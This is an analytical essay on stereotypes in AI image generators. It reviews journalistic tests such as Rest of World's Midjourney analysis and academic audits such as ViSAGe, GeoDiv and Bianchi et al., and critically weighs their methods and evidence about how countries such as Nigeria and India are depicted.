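The intervals again use Wilson's method. Sampling error clearly doesn't threaten these findings. Labelling error could matter more for the vaguer features, and the article gives no figures for how well the labellers agreed. Readers can check the labels themselves, though, because the newsroom offered access to the complete archive of pictures on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, according to the project's Online Journalism Awards entry, *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*.

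Almost all the Indian people looked over 60, with wrinkles and grey or white hair. Most wore prayer beads and a tilak, a forehead mark associated with Hinduism. Sangeeta Kamat of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who has studied diversity in Indian higher education, thought many of them resembled sadhus, a kind of spiritual teacher, but in more elaborate clothes than a sadhu would wear. None appeared to be Muslim, although Muslims are about 14% of India's population. At least two pictures showed Native American-style feathered headdresses, evidently because "Indian" has two meanings in English.

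The images generated from prompts for "a woman" were uniform in a different way. Most of the women looked between 18 and 40, whereas the men in most countries looked over 60. Chinese women wore hanfu, a historical style of dress, in front of floral backdrops. Indian women mostly had covered heads and saffron clothing, and Indonesian women wore headscarves or had flowers in their hair.

The women also had lighter skin. The journalists compared the pictures with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. For China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, the median picture of "a woman" was at least two types lighter than the median picture of "a person". The "person" pictures for those countries mostly showed men, so this roughly compares women with men. Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, connected the gap to colourism,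 a preference for lighter skin that puts more pressure on women. Lighting affects apparent skin tone, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Food was just as uniform. Indian meals came on silver platters and most Chinese meals came with chopsticks, while Turk's *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults* (2023), an extract from the article by its author, adds that Indonesian food appeared almost exclusively on banana leaves. The chopsticks often came in threes. Siu Yan Ho, who researches Chinese food culture at Hong Kong Baptist University, said that an odd number of chopsticks is extremely unlucky. This could be a purely technical fault, since image generators of the time were generally poor at counting, but it can still offend people who know what an odd number of chopsticks means.

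### The Nigerian pictures

The results for Nigeria are the most relevant to Africa, but the article describes them without exact counts. The pictures of "a Nigerian person" were strikingly similar. Many showed what looked like traditional clothing, but Doyin Atewologun, who runs a leadership and inclusion consultancy, could not connect it with any particular tradition. She described a generalised outfit of head ties, big earrings and necklaces, and short caps for the men, all in reds, yellows and oranges.

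Nigeria has more than 300 ethnic groups, and their clothes differ. Traditional Tiv clothing has black and white stripes, and a red cap has a special meaning among the Igbo, so a Nigerian could find the pictures wrong even as pictures of traditional dress. Atewologun also said the pictures lacked the country's range of skin tones and religions. About half of Nigerians are Muslim, yet very few of the pictures showed anything like a hijab. Part of the reason may be that most of the people drawn for every country except the United States were men. The pictures of "a Nigerian woman" would be a better test of whether Muslims were left out, but the article does not report how many of them showed a hijab.

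Poverty showed in the pictures of Nigerian houses, most of which looked run-down, with peeling paint or broken materials. Rest of World called these perhaps the most obviously offensive results of the whole test, but the article does not define "run-down" or give the number of houses behind "most". The same prompt with another country's name produced quite different houses. Mexican houses were blocky and bright yellow, blue or coral, Indonesian ones were steep A-frames among palm trees, and some Indian ones looked more like temples. The word "Nigeria" therefore probably caused the disrepair.

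Rest of World reported no huts or ragged clothes. The people it described in the pictures for Nigeria wore jewellery and bright cloth, so in this test the link with poverty appeared in houses, not dress. The grass-roofed huts in journalists' tests come from the Guardian's 2025 experiment, which used a different model and named Africa instead of a country.

The results of the street prompts do not divide simply between rich and poor countries either. Jakarta often had modern skyscrapers in the background, and almost every picture of Beijing had red paper lanterns. New Delhi commonly had visible air pollution and rubbish in the street, and one picture seemed to show a riot. The article reports no pattern for Abuja, Nigeria's capital. Someone could use the archive to count the run-down houses, the hijabs and whatever appears in the streets of Abuja.

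### Flags for the Americans

Midjourney's Americans were as uniform as its Nigerians and the other nationalities, so the pictures don't show that it stereotypes poorer countries in particular. All 100 Americans had a flag, while the journalists found no flags in the pictures of the other five nationalities. Ninety-four of the Americans were women. The pictures of American food also had flags on the food, and the American houses were gothic timber buildings that looked haunted.

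The counts partly show that naming any country reduces the variety of the pictures. The countries differ more in what the repeated feature implies. Viewers learn almost nothing from a flag about how Americans live, but a set of mostly run-down houses suggests that Nigerians are poor, and an old man in prayer beads suggests that Indians live in the past. The haunted houses were unflattering, but few people would take them as information about American housing.

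The effect on viewers may differ too. Most people who use these tools have seen many other pictures of the United States, and a misleading picture can do more harm when the viewer has few other sources of information about a place. Atewologun made the related point that people form beliefs about what is real from what they see.

The United States is the only rich country in the comparison, and it is also the home of Midjourney and of much of the English-language web. If Americans had come out better than Nigerians on some measure, wealth and familiarity would be equally good explanations. Adding Japan or Portugal would have helped to separate the two explanations.

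The journalists also did not prompt Midjourney with the bare nouns, such as "a person" or "a house". Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru worked on a study which found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion most often drew American scenes when the prompt named no country. If Midjourney behaved similarly, its pictures of "a person" may already have looked close to American, and adding the word "American" would have changed little except to add a flag. Generating 500 more pictures, 100 for each bare noun, would have tested this.

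### The Washington Post and Stable Diffusion XL

The Washington Post's November 2023 analysis covered pictures of people, homes and everyday objects made with Stable Diffusion XL, which Stability AI had released that July. For "a house" in different countries, the model drew curved traditional roofs for China, neat houses with lawns and porches for the United States, and dusty clay buildings on dirt roads for India. The Post presented these houses as examples and, unlike Rest of World, gave no counts, so they don't show how often the model produced such images.

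Comparing these examples with Midjourney's pictures suggests that a stereotype can depend a good deal on the generator. In the same autumn, one generator showed Indian houses as temple-like and the other showed them as clay, while the American house was haunted in one and suburban in the other. Both analyses found clichés, but someone who read only one would get a misleading idea of how AI generators in general stereotype India.

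The Post also compared some pictures with official figures, which Rest of World seldom did. About 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States in 2020 were white, but when the prompt described a person at social services, Stable Diffusion XL drew only people who were not white, most of them with dark skin. This comparison is limited to race and welfare within one country.

Stability AI told the Post that it had invested significantly in reducing bias in this model. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for DALL-E 3 that the model tended towards a Western point of view. Midjourney did not respond to Rest of World's requests for comment or to its questions about training data.

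Within days, the photography news site PetaPixel ran the Post's prompts on Midjourney and DALL-E and published the unedited output in *Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?* (2023). The DALL-E pictures came from an older version of the model, so the comparison was already slightly out of date when it appeared.

### Does a country name ask for a costume?

"A Mexican person" is an odd request. People usually mention a nationality because it matters, so a sombrero could be a reasonable guess at what the user wants. An illustrator given the same brief and unable to ask questions might well draw one. Captions probably work in a similar way. A Mexican newspaper has no reason to put the word "Mexican" under a photo of an accountant in Monterrey, but a travel site showing a dancer in costume does. If so, Midjourney may have learned correctly which pictures go with the phrase, and the test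 measured how people use the word "Mexican" more than any bias about Mexicans built into the model.

Amba Kak, executive director of the American policy research group AI Now, came closest to addressing this when she told Rest of World that a stereotype is still a stereotype when it is not negative, because it reflects a value judgement and narrows the variety people see. Atewologun answered more practically that Nigerians wear T-shirts, jeans and dresses. Both replies explain why 99 sombreros are a bad result for Mexicans, but neither addresses the claim that the prompt invited them.

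Pruthi partly accepts the mechanism behind the objection. He described image generators as purely associative, so a model that has learned to connect footballs with green fields will put a football on grass even if the prompt doesn't mention grass. Often that is what the user wants. Sasha Luccioni, who researches ethical and sustainable AI at the company Hugging Face, said this tendency makes the systems good but is also their "Achilles' heel".

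The counts are a better answer to the objection than the interviews. A turban might serve as a symbol of India, but being male and over 60 does not. Men made up 99 of the 100 Indian people pictured, though roughly half of Indians are female, and only about a tenth of Indians are over 60. Women made up 94% of the Americans pictured, far above their share of the US population. A user who wants a recognisable Indian or American has not asked for a particular age or sex.

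The houses also count against the objection. "A house in Nigeria" uses the country as a location, and peeling paint is not a national symbol. The same is true of rubbish in the streets of New Delhi. The objection does explain the sombreros and flags quite well, so those striking counts are the weakest evidence of how a model depicts a country.

Even if a request for a Nigerian person calls for traditional dress, that does not explain the repetition, since a hundred pictures could have included Tiv stripes, Igbo caps and Hausa robes. Image generators produce each picture without reference to earlier ones, so Midjourney could not have deliberately varied the set. But if it had learned several kinds of Nigerian dress, different random seeds should have produced more than one of them.

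A fairer prompt would give the person something ordinary to do. In 2025, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues used such prompts to generate pictures of people from 13 countries in the Global South, including Ethiopia, Egypt and Sudan, doing everyday activities. If a model puts a traditional costume on someone cooking dinner or riding a bus, it is much harder to attribute the costume to the prompt's wording.

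### What the counts can establish

The design shows uniformity very well. Readers don't need statistics to see it when 99 of the 100 pictures in a grid have the same hat, and anyone can look at the archive and disagree. The judges of the Online Journalism Awards gave the project a prize for small newsrooms and praised it as an introduction to the subject for people who know little about AI.

The journalists' counts are much less informative about error. Readers know roughly the true figures for age and sex, and the Indian pictures are far from them. But most readers don't know what share of real houses are run-down, and a housing survey would help only if its definition of "run-down" worked for both real and generated houses. Religion is even harder to check because the journalists could count only visible signs of it, so a labeller would not identify an Indian Muslim in a plain shirt as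 Muslim.

The count also cannot show which of several plausible guesses about the cause is right. McInerney suggested that the many American women might reflect how many white actresses, models and bloggers appear in American media. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University thought that women in some cultures might be less willing to put pictures of themselves online, and also pointed to the habits of the people who label training pictures.

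The results also describe only one product, Midjourney, as it was in 2023. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, raised the same objection late that year in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*. It pointed out that BuzzFeed's dolls, the experiment with doctors and Rest of World's analysis had all used Midjourney.

### Later tests by journalists

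AlgorithmWatch tried the same prompts on Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Kandinsky, a Russian model. The prompts were full sentences about people doing something, so they partly avoid the objection to bare country names. One was "A Chinese businessperson eats traditional Spanish food in Barcelona." Midjourney always drew a man, very often an overweight one. Tapas are normally eaten with a fork, but Firefly gave the diners chopsticks and Kandinsky showed them eating with their hands, apparently because the prompt included a nationality.

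Another prompt described a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in a cancer ward in Oslo. Because it moves the scene out of Africa, this is close to one of the controls that would help explain the Midjourney experiment with doctors. None of the three generators drew a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child in its 16 pictures, and AlgorithmWatch got the same result with several other prompts. An African setting therefore cannot fully explain the earlier failure. However, the prompt did not specify either person's skin colour, and a generator that produced no such picture in 16 attempts might still produce one as often as one time in five.

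AlgorithmWatch judged Midjourney the worst of the three. Firefly seemed to rewrite prompts automatically to vary skin colour and sex, sometimes with comical results. To counter American bias, it also adapted images to the user's country. For "a presidential candidate is giving a speech in the street", it changed the flags and background to suit Spain or Germany, although voters in neither country elect a president. The scenes still looked American to the reporter. Midjourney had shown flags only with Americans, and flag-waving was unpopular in Germany until recently.

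Several developers tried such fixes over the following months. *Rendering misrepresentation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes failed attempts in which some tools still didn't draw diverse subjects and others added diversity where it made no sense.

In April 2024 a reporter for the technology site The Verge tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator to draw an Asian person with a white friend or spouse. *Meta's AI image generator can't imagine an Asian man* (2024) reports a single success. The generator also added cultural dress that the prompts had not mentioned. This is harder to excuse than putting a sombrero on "a Mexican person", because a request for two friends gives no reason for a costume.

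Engadget's *Meta’s AI image generator struggles to create images of couples* confirmed the main result with its own prompts, apart from a couple of successes. It also repeated The Verge's observation that the Asian men in Meta's images tended to look older and the Asian women younger. Rest of World had found the same age gap in Midjourney, so it was not limited to one company's model. Neither Engadget nor The Verge generated a large, fixed set of pictures, and "Asian" covers many nationalities, so their tests support Rest of World's only in a general way.

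A newer investigation, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2025, looked within a single country and reported caste bias in OpenAI's products in India, including ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, an online post about the investigation, says that 3 of the first 10 pictures for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Dalits, once called untouchables, are at the bottom of the caste system. The count is a rough measure, with a 95% interval from 11% to 60%, and the prompt's strange wording invites a stereotype even more openly than a country name alone does. But a count of pictures for "an Indian person" could not have detected this problem, because that prompt does not distinguish between castes.

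No outlet appears to have repeated the 3,000-picture analysis on a 2026 model. The Guardian's December 2025 test is the closest, but its prompt named a whole continent and a volunteer, so it does not show what a current model produces for "a house in Nigeria".

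## Research audits that label thousands of pictures by nationality

Academic researchers have covered many more countries than Rest of World's journalists did, and some decided in advance what would count as a stereotype. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures of 135 nationalities with a written list of stereotypes. Attributes on the list were about three times as likely to appear as other attributes. That figure is an average across groups with large differences between them, and it depends on who wrote the list and who labelled the pictures.

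### From a list of words to marked pictures

Jha and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, started with SeeGULL, a 2023 collection of close to 7,000 stereotypes that researchers had compiled with the help of generative models. Each entry pairs a nationality with a word or phrase, such as Mexicans with "sombrero" or Germans with "practical".

The researchers first separated attributes that a picture can show, such as a sombrero, from those it can't, such as practicality. Three annotators rated how strongly they agreed that an image could depict each of the 1,994 distinct attributes. An attribute stayed on the list only if all three agreed or strongly agreed, which left 385. "Hat" was an easy case, but "poor" also passed because the scale let annotators agree if they could infer an attribute from visual cues.

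Australians had 63 surviving attributes, Mexicans 46, Indians 34 and Ethiopians 27, while about 30 nationalities had only one each.

The researchers then generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022. For each nationality, they used three prompts ("a photo of" the person, "a portrait of" the person, and the noun phrase alone) and made five pictures per prompt, giving 15 pictures per nationality and 2,025 in all.

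Three annotators then examined each picture. They saw five attributes at a time, drawn from a pool of the nationality's stereotypes and an equal number of random visual attributes that SeeGULL does not link with it. They ticked the ones they could see, or "none of the above", and drew boxes around the evidence. In total they judged 40,057 picture-attribute pairs. The annotators did not know which nationality the prompt had named. This strengthens the design, because someone who knows that a picture is meant to show a Bangladeshi may expect to see poverty.

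### What "three times as likely" means

The score for an attribute is the number of times annotators ticked it divided by the number of times they saw it. "Poor" scored 0.5 for Bangladeshis. Jha and colleagues take this to mean that poverty is visible in about half the pictures, but the score could be the same if annotators disagreed about most of the pictures.

For each nationality, the researchers divided the average score of its stereotypical attributes by the average score of the random ones. They published these ratios for the 105 groups with more than one visual stereotype. Across those groups, annotators ticked a stereotypical attribute about 12% of the time and a random one about 4% of the time, a ratio of about three. Most of the stereotypes on the list were therefore missing from most of the pictures.

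| Group | Stereotypical attributes | Random attributes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese | 38% | 1% | 27.4 |
| Togolese | 35% | 0% | none |
| Liberian | 33% | under 0.5% | 75.0 |
| Zimbabwean | 32% | 0% | none |
| Ghanaian | 28% | 4% | 7.9 |
| Bangladeshi | 26% | 3% | 7.4 |
| Mexican | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Swedish | 10% | 0% | none |
| Nigerian | 8% | under 0.5% | 27.3 |
| American | 8% | 4% | 1.9 |
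| Eritrean | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |

African groups had many of the highest rates in the first column, and Nepalis and Nicaraguans were close behind. The ratios are much less reliable. Annotators ticked stereotypical attributes at a rate of 8% for both Nigerians and Americans, and the Nigerian ratio is 14 times as high only because they almost never ticked the random attributes in the Nigerian pictures. Twenty groups, including Swedes and Danes, have no ratio because their random attributes never appeared. In 18 groups, including Eritreans, Gambians and the French, the random attributes appeared more often than the stereotypes.

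The wording of the list also affects the rates. The most likely attributes for Sudanese people were "dark", "thin", "skinny" and "underweight", so one slim figure could count towards three of these attributes. The tables list the people of Nepal twice, apparently because SeeGULL treats "Nepali" and "Nepalese" as different groups. One entry has a rate of 32% and the other 3%.

Jha and colleagues also scored how offensive each group's pictures were. They averaged SeeGULL's offensiveness ratings for the stereotypes that annotators had found in the pictures, then multiplied the average by how often stereotypes appeared. Groups from Africa, South America and South East Asia generally scored worse than others. The five groups with the worst scores were Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians, and the five with the best were Australians, Swedes, Danes, Norwegians and Nepalese.

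The offensiveness ratings are weaker evidence than the ticks because they apply to words, so a dignified portrait and a degrading one count equally if both are ticked "poor". Three of the five worst groups also had very few stereotypes in their pictures, with rates of 2% for Jordanians, 4% for Albanians and 5% for Gabonese. A few ticks for very offensive words may have been enough to rank them among the worst. The regional pattern is more believable than any one country's place in the ranking.

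### Whose list and whose eyes

All the annotators lived in the United States. In the first step, one person of Asian origin, one of European origin and one of North American origin rated each attribute, so nobody of African origin helped decide what counts as visible. The people who marked the pictures identified with various nationalities.

This hardly matters for a sombrero, but it does for "poor". Someone in the United States may take a bare concrete wall as a sign of poverty, while someone in Dhaka may see the same wall as part of an ordinary middle-class street. The filter for attributes that an image can depict also let through at least one that nobody can see, an ethnic slur for Mexicans. Annotators then ticked it in the Mexican pictures, which can only have meant that the person looked Mexican to them.

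Jha and colleagues measure how well pictures match a list of stereotypes, not how accurate the pictures are. A stereotype on the list can be true. Most Sudanese people have dark skin, for example, but "dark" still adds to the Sudanese score. The researchers acknowledge that not every such attribute is undesirable, and they leave developers to decide which ones a model should reproduce.

Some stereotypes are also more harmful than others. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan evaluators thought stereotyped pictures could damage their country's tourism, while Swiss evaluators saw an idealised Switzerland that their country promotes to tourists.

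The annotators could tick only what was on the list, so its contents matter as much as who the annotators were. Researchers have since collected stereotypes within Africa, and many of these concern groups other than nationalities. *AfriStereo* (2025) contains 1,163 stereotypes from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. *SAFARI* (2026), which covers Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, includes 327 stereotypes about professions, such as corrupt police officers and disrespectful nurses, and 1,034 about men or women. Many others concern ethnic groups, such as the association of the Ewe in Ghana or the Kamba in Kenya with witchcraft.

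Both projects were made to test language models, and a filter for visible attributes would remove much of their content. But they show that an audit by nationality alone misses some stereotypes. If a model drew every Ghanaian police officer taking a bribe, Ghanaians would recognise the stereotype at once, while an audit that asked only for "a Ghanaian person" would never produce the picture.

### Rich, poor and unspecified

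In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues tested what they call stereotypical pull. They generated three sets of pictures for each nationality. The default set used a neutral prompt, such as "a Bangladeshi person". The second set used a prompt with a stereotypical attribute ("a poor Bangladeshi person"), and the third used one with an attribute that SeeGULL does not link with the group ("a rich Bangladeshi person").

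They compared the sets with CLIP, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers. The similarity of two pictures with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs of pictures from two sets. These are the results for Bangladeshi and Swiss people, averaged over all the attributes tested and not just wealth:

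| Sets compared | Bangladeshi | Swiss |
|---|---|---|
| Default and stereotypical | 0.950 | 0.883 |
| Default and non-stereotypical | 0.924 | 0.834 |
| Stereotypical and non-stereotypical | 0.910 | 0.827 |

In both columns, the default pictures are closer to the stereotypical set than to the other set. This was true of 121 of the 135 nationalities, compared with the 67 or 68 expected by chance. A neutral prompt therefore tends to produce something like the stereotype, for rich and poor countries alike.

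The claim that the pull is stronger for the Global South needs qualifying. The gap between the first two rows is 0.027 for Bangladeshis and 0.048 for the Swiss, so the Swiss default leans further towards its stereotype (being rich, in the researchers' example). But all three sets of Bangladeshi pictures look alike, and adding "rich" to the prompt changed the picture of a Bangladeshi less than that of a Swiss person. The groups whose three sets were most alike included South Sudanese, Nigeriens, North Koreans, Djiboutians, Mauritanians and Malawians.

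This could mean that the model tends not to show Bangladeshis as rich even when prompted to, or that its pictures of Bangladeshis vary little whatever the prompt adds. A missing comparison, between two separate batches of "a Bangladeshi person", would help to tell these explanations apart. If those batches had a similarity of 0.96, a score of 0.91 for rich and poor would be a clear change. If they also scored 0.91, the words "rich" and "poor" would have changed almost nothing.

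The experiment also helps explain the odd result for Nepal. "Nepali" and "Nepalese" had almost identical average scores here, 0.953 and 0.955. The model probably drew much the same people for both words, so the tenfold gap in the ticks most likely came from the two lists of attributes.

Jha and colleagues also tried to replace the annotators with software that wrote 50 captions for each picture and searched them for words on the list. Annotators had marked as likely only about 45% of the stereotypes the software found. For pictures of Indians, it reported cows and elephants that were not necessarily there. The captioning software may have had its own stereotypes about India, which would make it unreliable for detecting stereotypes in the pictures.

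### The same clothes for every activity

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, used prompts about everyday activities, where a costume is less expected than in prompts that give only a nationality. They define exoticism as exaggerating certain features of a culture in general depictions of it, often making the depictions less accurate. They tested whether the exaggerated features remained when the prompt changed the scene.

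The researchers asked for pictures of people from 13 countries in the Global South and three in the Global North (the United States, Britain and Australia) who were cooking, hiking, taking a flight, buying groceries, playing sports, or at home or at work. They used Stable Diffusion XL between March and May 2025, and added pictures from DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT, for comparison. In the main text they report 25 Stable Diffusion pictures per prompt, but in the appendix they describe 480 prompts run twice each, for 960 generations, so the sample size is unclear.

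For each country, the researchers used CLIP to compare the pictures of activities with pictures of "a person from" that country. They took a high similarity score to mean that the same outfit kept appearing instead of changing with the activity.

| Country | Average | Lowest activity | Highest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 0.88 | 0.73 (sports) | 0.93 (at home) |
| Sudan | 0.81 | 0.71 (sports) | 0.92 (hiking) |
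| Libya | 0.77 | 0.63 (sports) | 0.91 (at home) |
| Egypt | 0.73 | 0.68 (sports) | 0.81 (at home) |
| Ethiopia | 0.72 | 0.59 (flight) | 0.77 (at work) |
| Colombia | 0.63 | 0.46 (flight) | 0.79 (groceries) |
| Australia | 0.42 | 0.32 (groceries) | 0.52 (cooking) |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | 0.38 (at home) | 0.44 (cooking) |
| United States | 0.36 | 0.29 (at home) | 0.48 (at work) |

The 13 southern countries averaged 0.74 and the three northern ones 0.40. In the example pictures, Egyptians wear the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, on an aeroplane and in the kitchen. Mexicans hike and play football in sombreros, and people from Papua New Guinea shop shirtless in face paint. Americans and Britons wear aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf.

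The size of the gap is less certain. Ghosh and colleagues used earlier research to choose northern countries that generators were known to depict well and southern ones they were known to depict with bias. The study therefore compares two ends of a range, and Japan, Poland or South Africa could fall anywhere between them. Even among the chosen countries, a Colombian on a flight (0.46) scored below an American at work (0.48).

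The scores also reflect the whole picture, not just the clothes. If the model put every Sudanese person in front of the same sandy background, the score would rise even if their outfits changed. The researchers checked by eye for misleading scores and found none, but the example they give is similar clothes in different colours scoring too low. Different clothes scoring too high would be a more serious error for their argument. They argue that using CLIP adds no bias because Stable Diffusion already relies on it, but this could just as well mean that the scoring and the image generation share a weakness. If CLIP has learned few distinctions between kinds of Sudanese dress, it will rate them all as alike.

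CLIP scores also have no fixed meaning across studies. Jha and colleagues got 0.88 when they compared default images of Americans with stereotyped ones, while Ghosh and colleagues got 0.36 for images of Americans with and without an activity. The prompts, the models and possibly the version of CLIP differ, so only comparisons within a study are useful. Counting the nemes and sombreros would have been slower, but any reader could have interpreted and checked the result.

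### Indigenous people, castes and regions

The low American and Australian scores don't apply to everyone in those countries. When Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to their prompts, people from both countries appeared in feathers and traditional ornaments whatever they were doing. Americans who were asked to wear caps got baseball caps, while Indigenous Americans kept their feathered headgear. At work, the Americans and Australians sat at desks, but the Indigenous people handled sticks in what looked like the countryside. A gathering of Indigenous Americans "in Parliament" took place around a fire. (The United States has a Congress, which may have made that prompt harder, but other Americans got chairs and a chamber.)

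The same thing happened within India, which averaged 0.70 as a whole. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed by one word:

| What differed | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin or Dalit professor | In a classroom | Outdoors, with students on the ground |
| Brahmin or Dalit person at a temple | Inside | Outside |
| Hindu or Muslim surgeon | Surgical cap | Religious skullcap |
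| Hindu or Muslim person going to school | A boy | A girl in a headscarf |
| University speaker from Delhi or Nagaland | In an auditorium, with varied clothes | Apparently outdoors, with everyone in red |

Brahmins are at the top of the Hindu caste order. Dalits have long been excluded from temples, so the second row of the table reproduces a form of discrimination that is now illegal in India. Nagaland is in the country's northeast, a region that other Indians often treat as foreign. The researchers also found red clothing in pictures of people from Meghalaya and Assam, and could not explain it.

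These results do not divide simply into North and South. Pictures of Indigenous Americans resemble those of Papua New Guineans more than those of other Americans, and a Brahmin professor is shown in a classroom while a Dalit professor is not. A plausible common factor is how outsiders have usually photographed each group, though this study cannot test that.

The evidence for differences within countries is thinner than for differences between them. For each activity, Ghosh and colleagues made 25 pictures with Stable Diffusion and one with DALL-E 3, but they published only selected examples and no counts. They interpreted the pictures without independent annotators. All four grew up in India, which helps them see what the temple picture implies, but they say they lack the background to judge northeastern dress. Counting how many of the 25 Dalit professors were teaching outdoors would provide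 stronger evidence than a striking pair of pictures.

### Places instead of people

In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open models (FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion) for photos of ten ordinary things, such as a house, a car or a cooking pot, rather than people, in each of 16 countries. Each model made 250 pictures of each thing in each country, or 160,000 in all. Because so many pictures would be hard to label by hand, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each one from 1 to 5 for wealth and for physical condition, and answered questions about details such as the road surface.

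Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average wealth score of 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain averaged 3.53. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in the background of 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, whereas 85% of those in the United States showed paved roads. FLUX.1 made nearly everything look polished and well kept, and its pictures varied less than those of the older models.

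Looking poor is different from looking uniform. Basu and colleagues measured variety with a score that runs from 0, when every picture gives the same answer to a question, to 1, when all the possible answers are equally common. For n possible answers and an entropy H (a measure of how evenly the answers are spread), it is:

score = (e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

If the road question had only two answers, paved and unpaved, Nigeria would score 0.71 and the United States 0.53, so Nigeria's roads would count as more varied even though most of them are dirt. Over all the measures, Egypt's pictures were the most varied and India's the least, and Nigeria's were slightly more varied than those of the United States.

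The researchers also calculated the Vendi score, which measures variety by comparing pictures much as the CLIP studies do. Its correlation was 0.56 with variety in the objects' appearance but only 0.06 with variety in their physical condition. A set of pictures may therefore score as varied because the houses have different shapes, even if all of them are falling down.

Using an AI rater raises the question of standards again, because Gemini may have learned the same associations as the generators. Basu and colleagues had people from the countries rate a sample, and Gemini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for condition. But they could not find enough participants in Nigeria or Turkey, so no Nigerian checked the ratings behind the finding about Nigeria. The road surfaces are more reliable evidence, because recognising gravel takes less judgement than recognising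 poverty.

Unlike most auditors, Basu and colleagues also compared the generated pictures with real ones from GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects photographed by people in many countries. About 96% of GeoDE's cooking pots were indoors. In the generated pictures, the share ranged from 1% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 57% with FLUX.1. Outdoor settings may have been so common because they make the country easier to recognise.

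All four of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them rewrites the prompt, though commercial services often do. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without a country and then with 31 combinations of language and place, making 8,960 prompts in total.

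The researchers measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten text compared with the version that named no country. Naming the United States changed it least. For non-Western and non-English-speaking places, the rewriters tended to add the same narrow set of words to prompts on unrelated subjects, and many of those words were recognisable stereotypes. To test whether the added words changed the pictures, the researchers gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open models without a rewriter. They concluded that the rewriting itself causes some of the stereotyping. That test covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, so it provides no direct evidence about African countries.

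In the older results, the sombreros and nemes headdresses from Stable Diffusion XL must come from the image model, because it has no prompt rewriter. For the matching DALL-E 3 pictures, a rewriter could have added the sombrero to the prompt. In that case, retraining only the image model might not remove it.

No published 2026 audit appears to have counted what current generators draw for "a street in Lagos". The closest study is of Vienna, a rich European city. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) gave OpenAI's models the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" in 30 separate sessions each. St Stephen's Cathedral was the main landmark in 29 of the 30 pictures from GPT Image 1. By one measure, DALL-E 2, the oldest model tested, had the most even spread of landmarks, although a third of its pictures had no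 identifiable landmark.

The same test would be easy to run for Lagos. Besides counting landmarks, it would have to record the road surface and the state of the buildings, because these made Nigeria look poor in the pictures of cars and houses.

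## Tests of whether different wording or newer models remove the link with poverty

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) reworded the prompt "an African man and his house", but Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced huts. When other researchers repeated part of the test in 2024, adding the word "fancy" changed the house in the newest version, Stable Diffusion XL, but that version still depicted poverty when the prompt did not specify wealth.

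### A fancy house, a mansion and a wealthy man

Bianchi and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, first changed only the nationality in prompts about a man and his belongings. They then tried counter-stereotype prompts, which ask outright for the opposite of what the model tends to draw. These are the results from Stable Diffusion:

| Prompt | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|
| An American man with his car | A shiny new car |
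| An Ethiopian man with his car | A car in bad condition |
| An African man and his fancy house | A simple hut or broken structure |
| An African man and his mansion | Much the same |
| A wealthy African man and his house | The same kind of house, with the man in a suit |
| A white poor person | Mostly darker skin, with added features such as blue eyes |

The fancy house is the clearest failure, because the adjective describes the house. In "a wealthy African man and his house" the adjective describes the man, and the model did change him by putting him in a suit, though Bianchi and colleagues object that a suit is a Western sign of wealth. The house in that picture isn't strictly an error, since the prompt didn't describe it, but it suggests that the model's default for an African house was so strong that even a rich owner didn't change it.

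The last row shows the reverse link, from poverty to dark skin. Adding the vaguer phrase "from diverse cultures" to prompts produced more varied software developers and flight attendants, but 100 pictures each of "exotic" and "terrorist" faces changed little. The researchers suspect that the model associated "diverse" with being different from white Americans.

A Google image search for "African man and his mansion" turned up a man in opulent African clothes in front of an ornate house, so a complete lack of suitable photographs can't explain the missing mansion. But a search can find a single rare picture, and a few pictures of mansions among many of huts may have little effect on a generator's training.

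Bianchi and colleagues also tested OpenAI's DALL-E, which included measures against bias. It drew a plainer, more worn house for "an African man standing next to a house" than for an American. In its images, families in Kenya and cars in Ethiopia looked poorer than those in California. When the prompt put an African man and an American man beside one house, the house was American in style and in good condition. The researchers infer that the model could not separate race, nationality and wealth. However, the prompt doesn't specify whose house it is, so an American house is a reasonable result.

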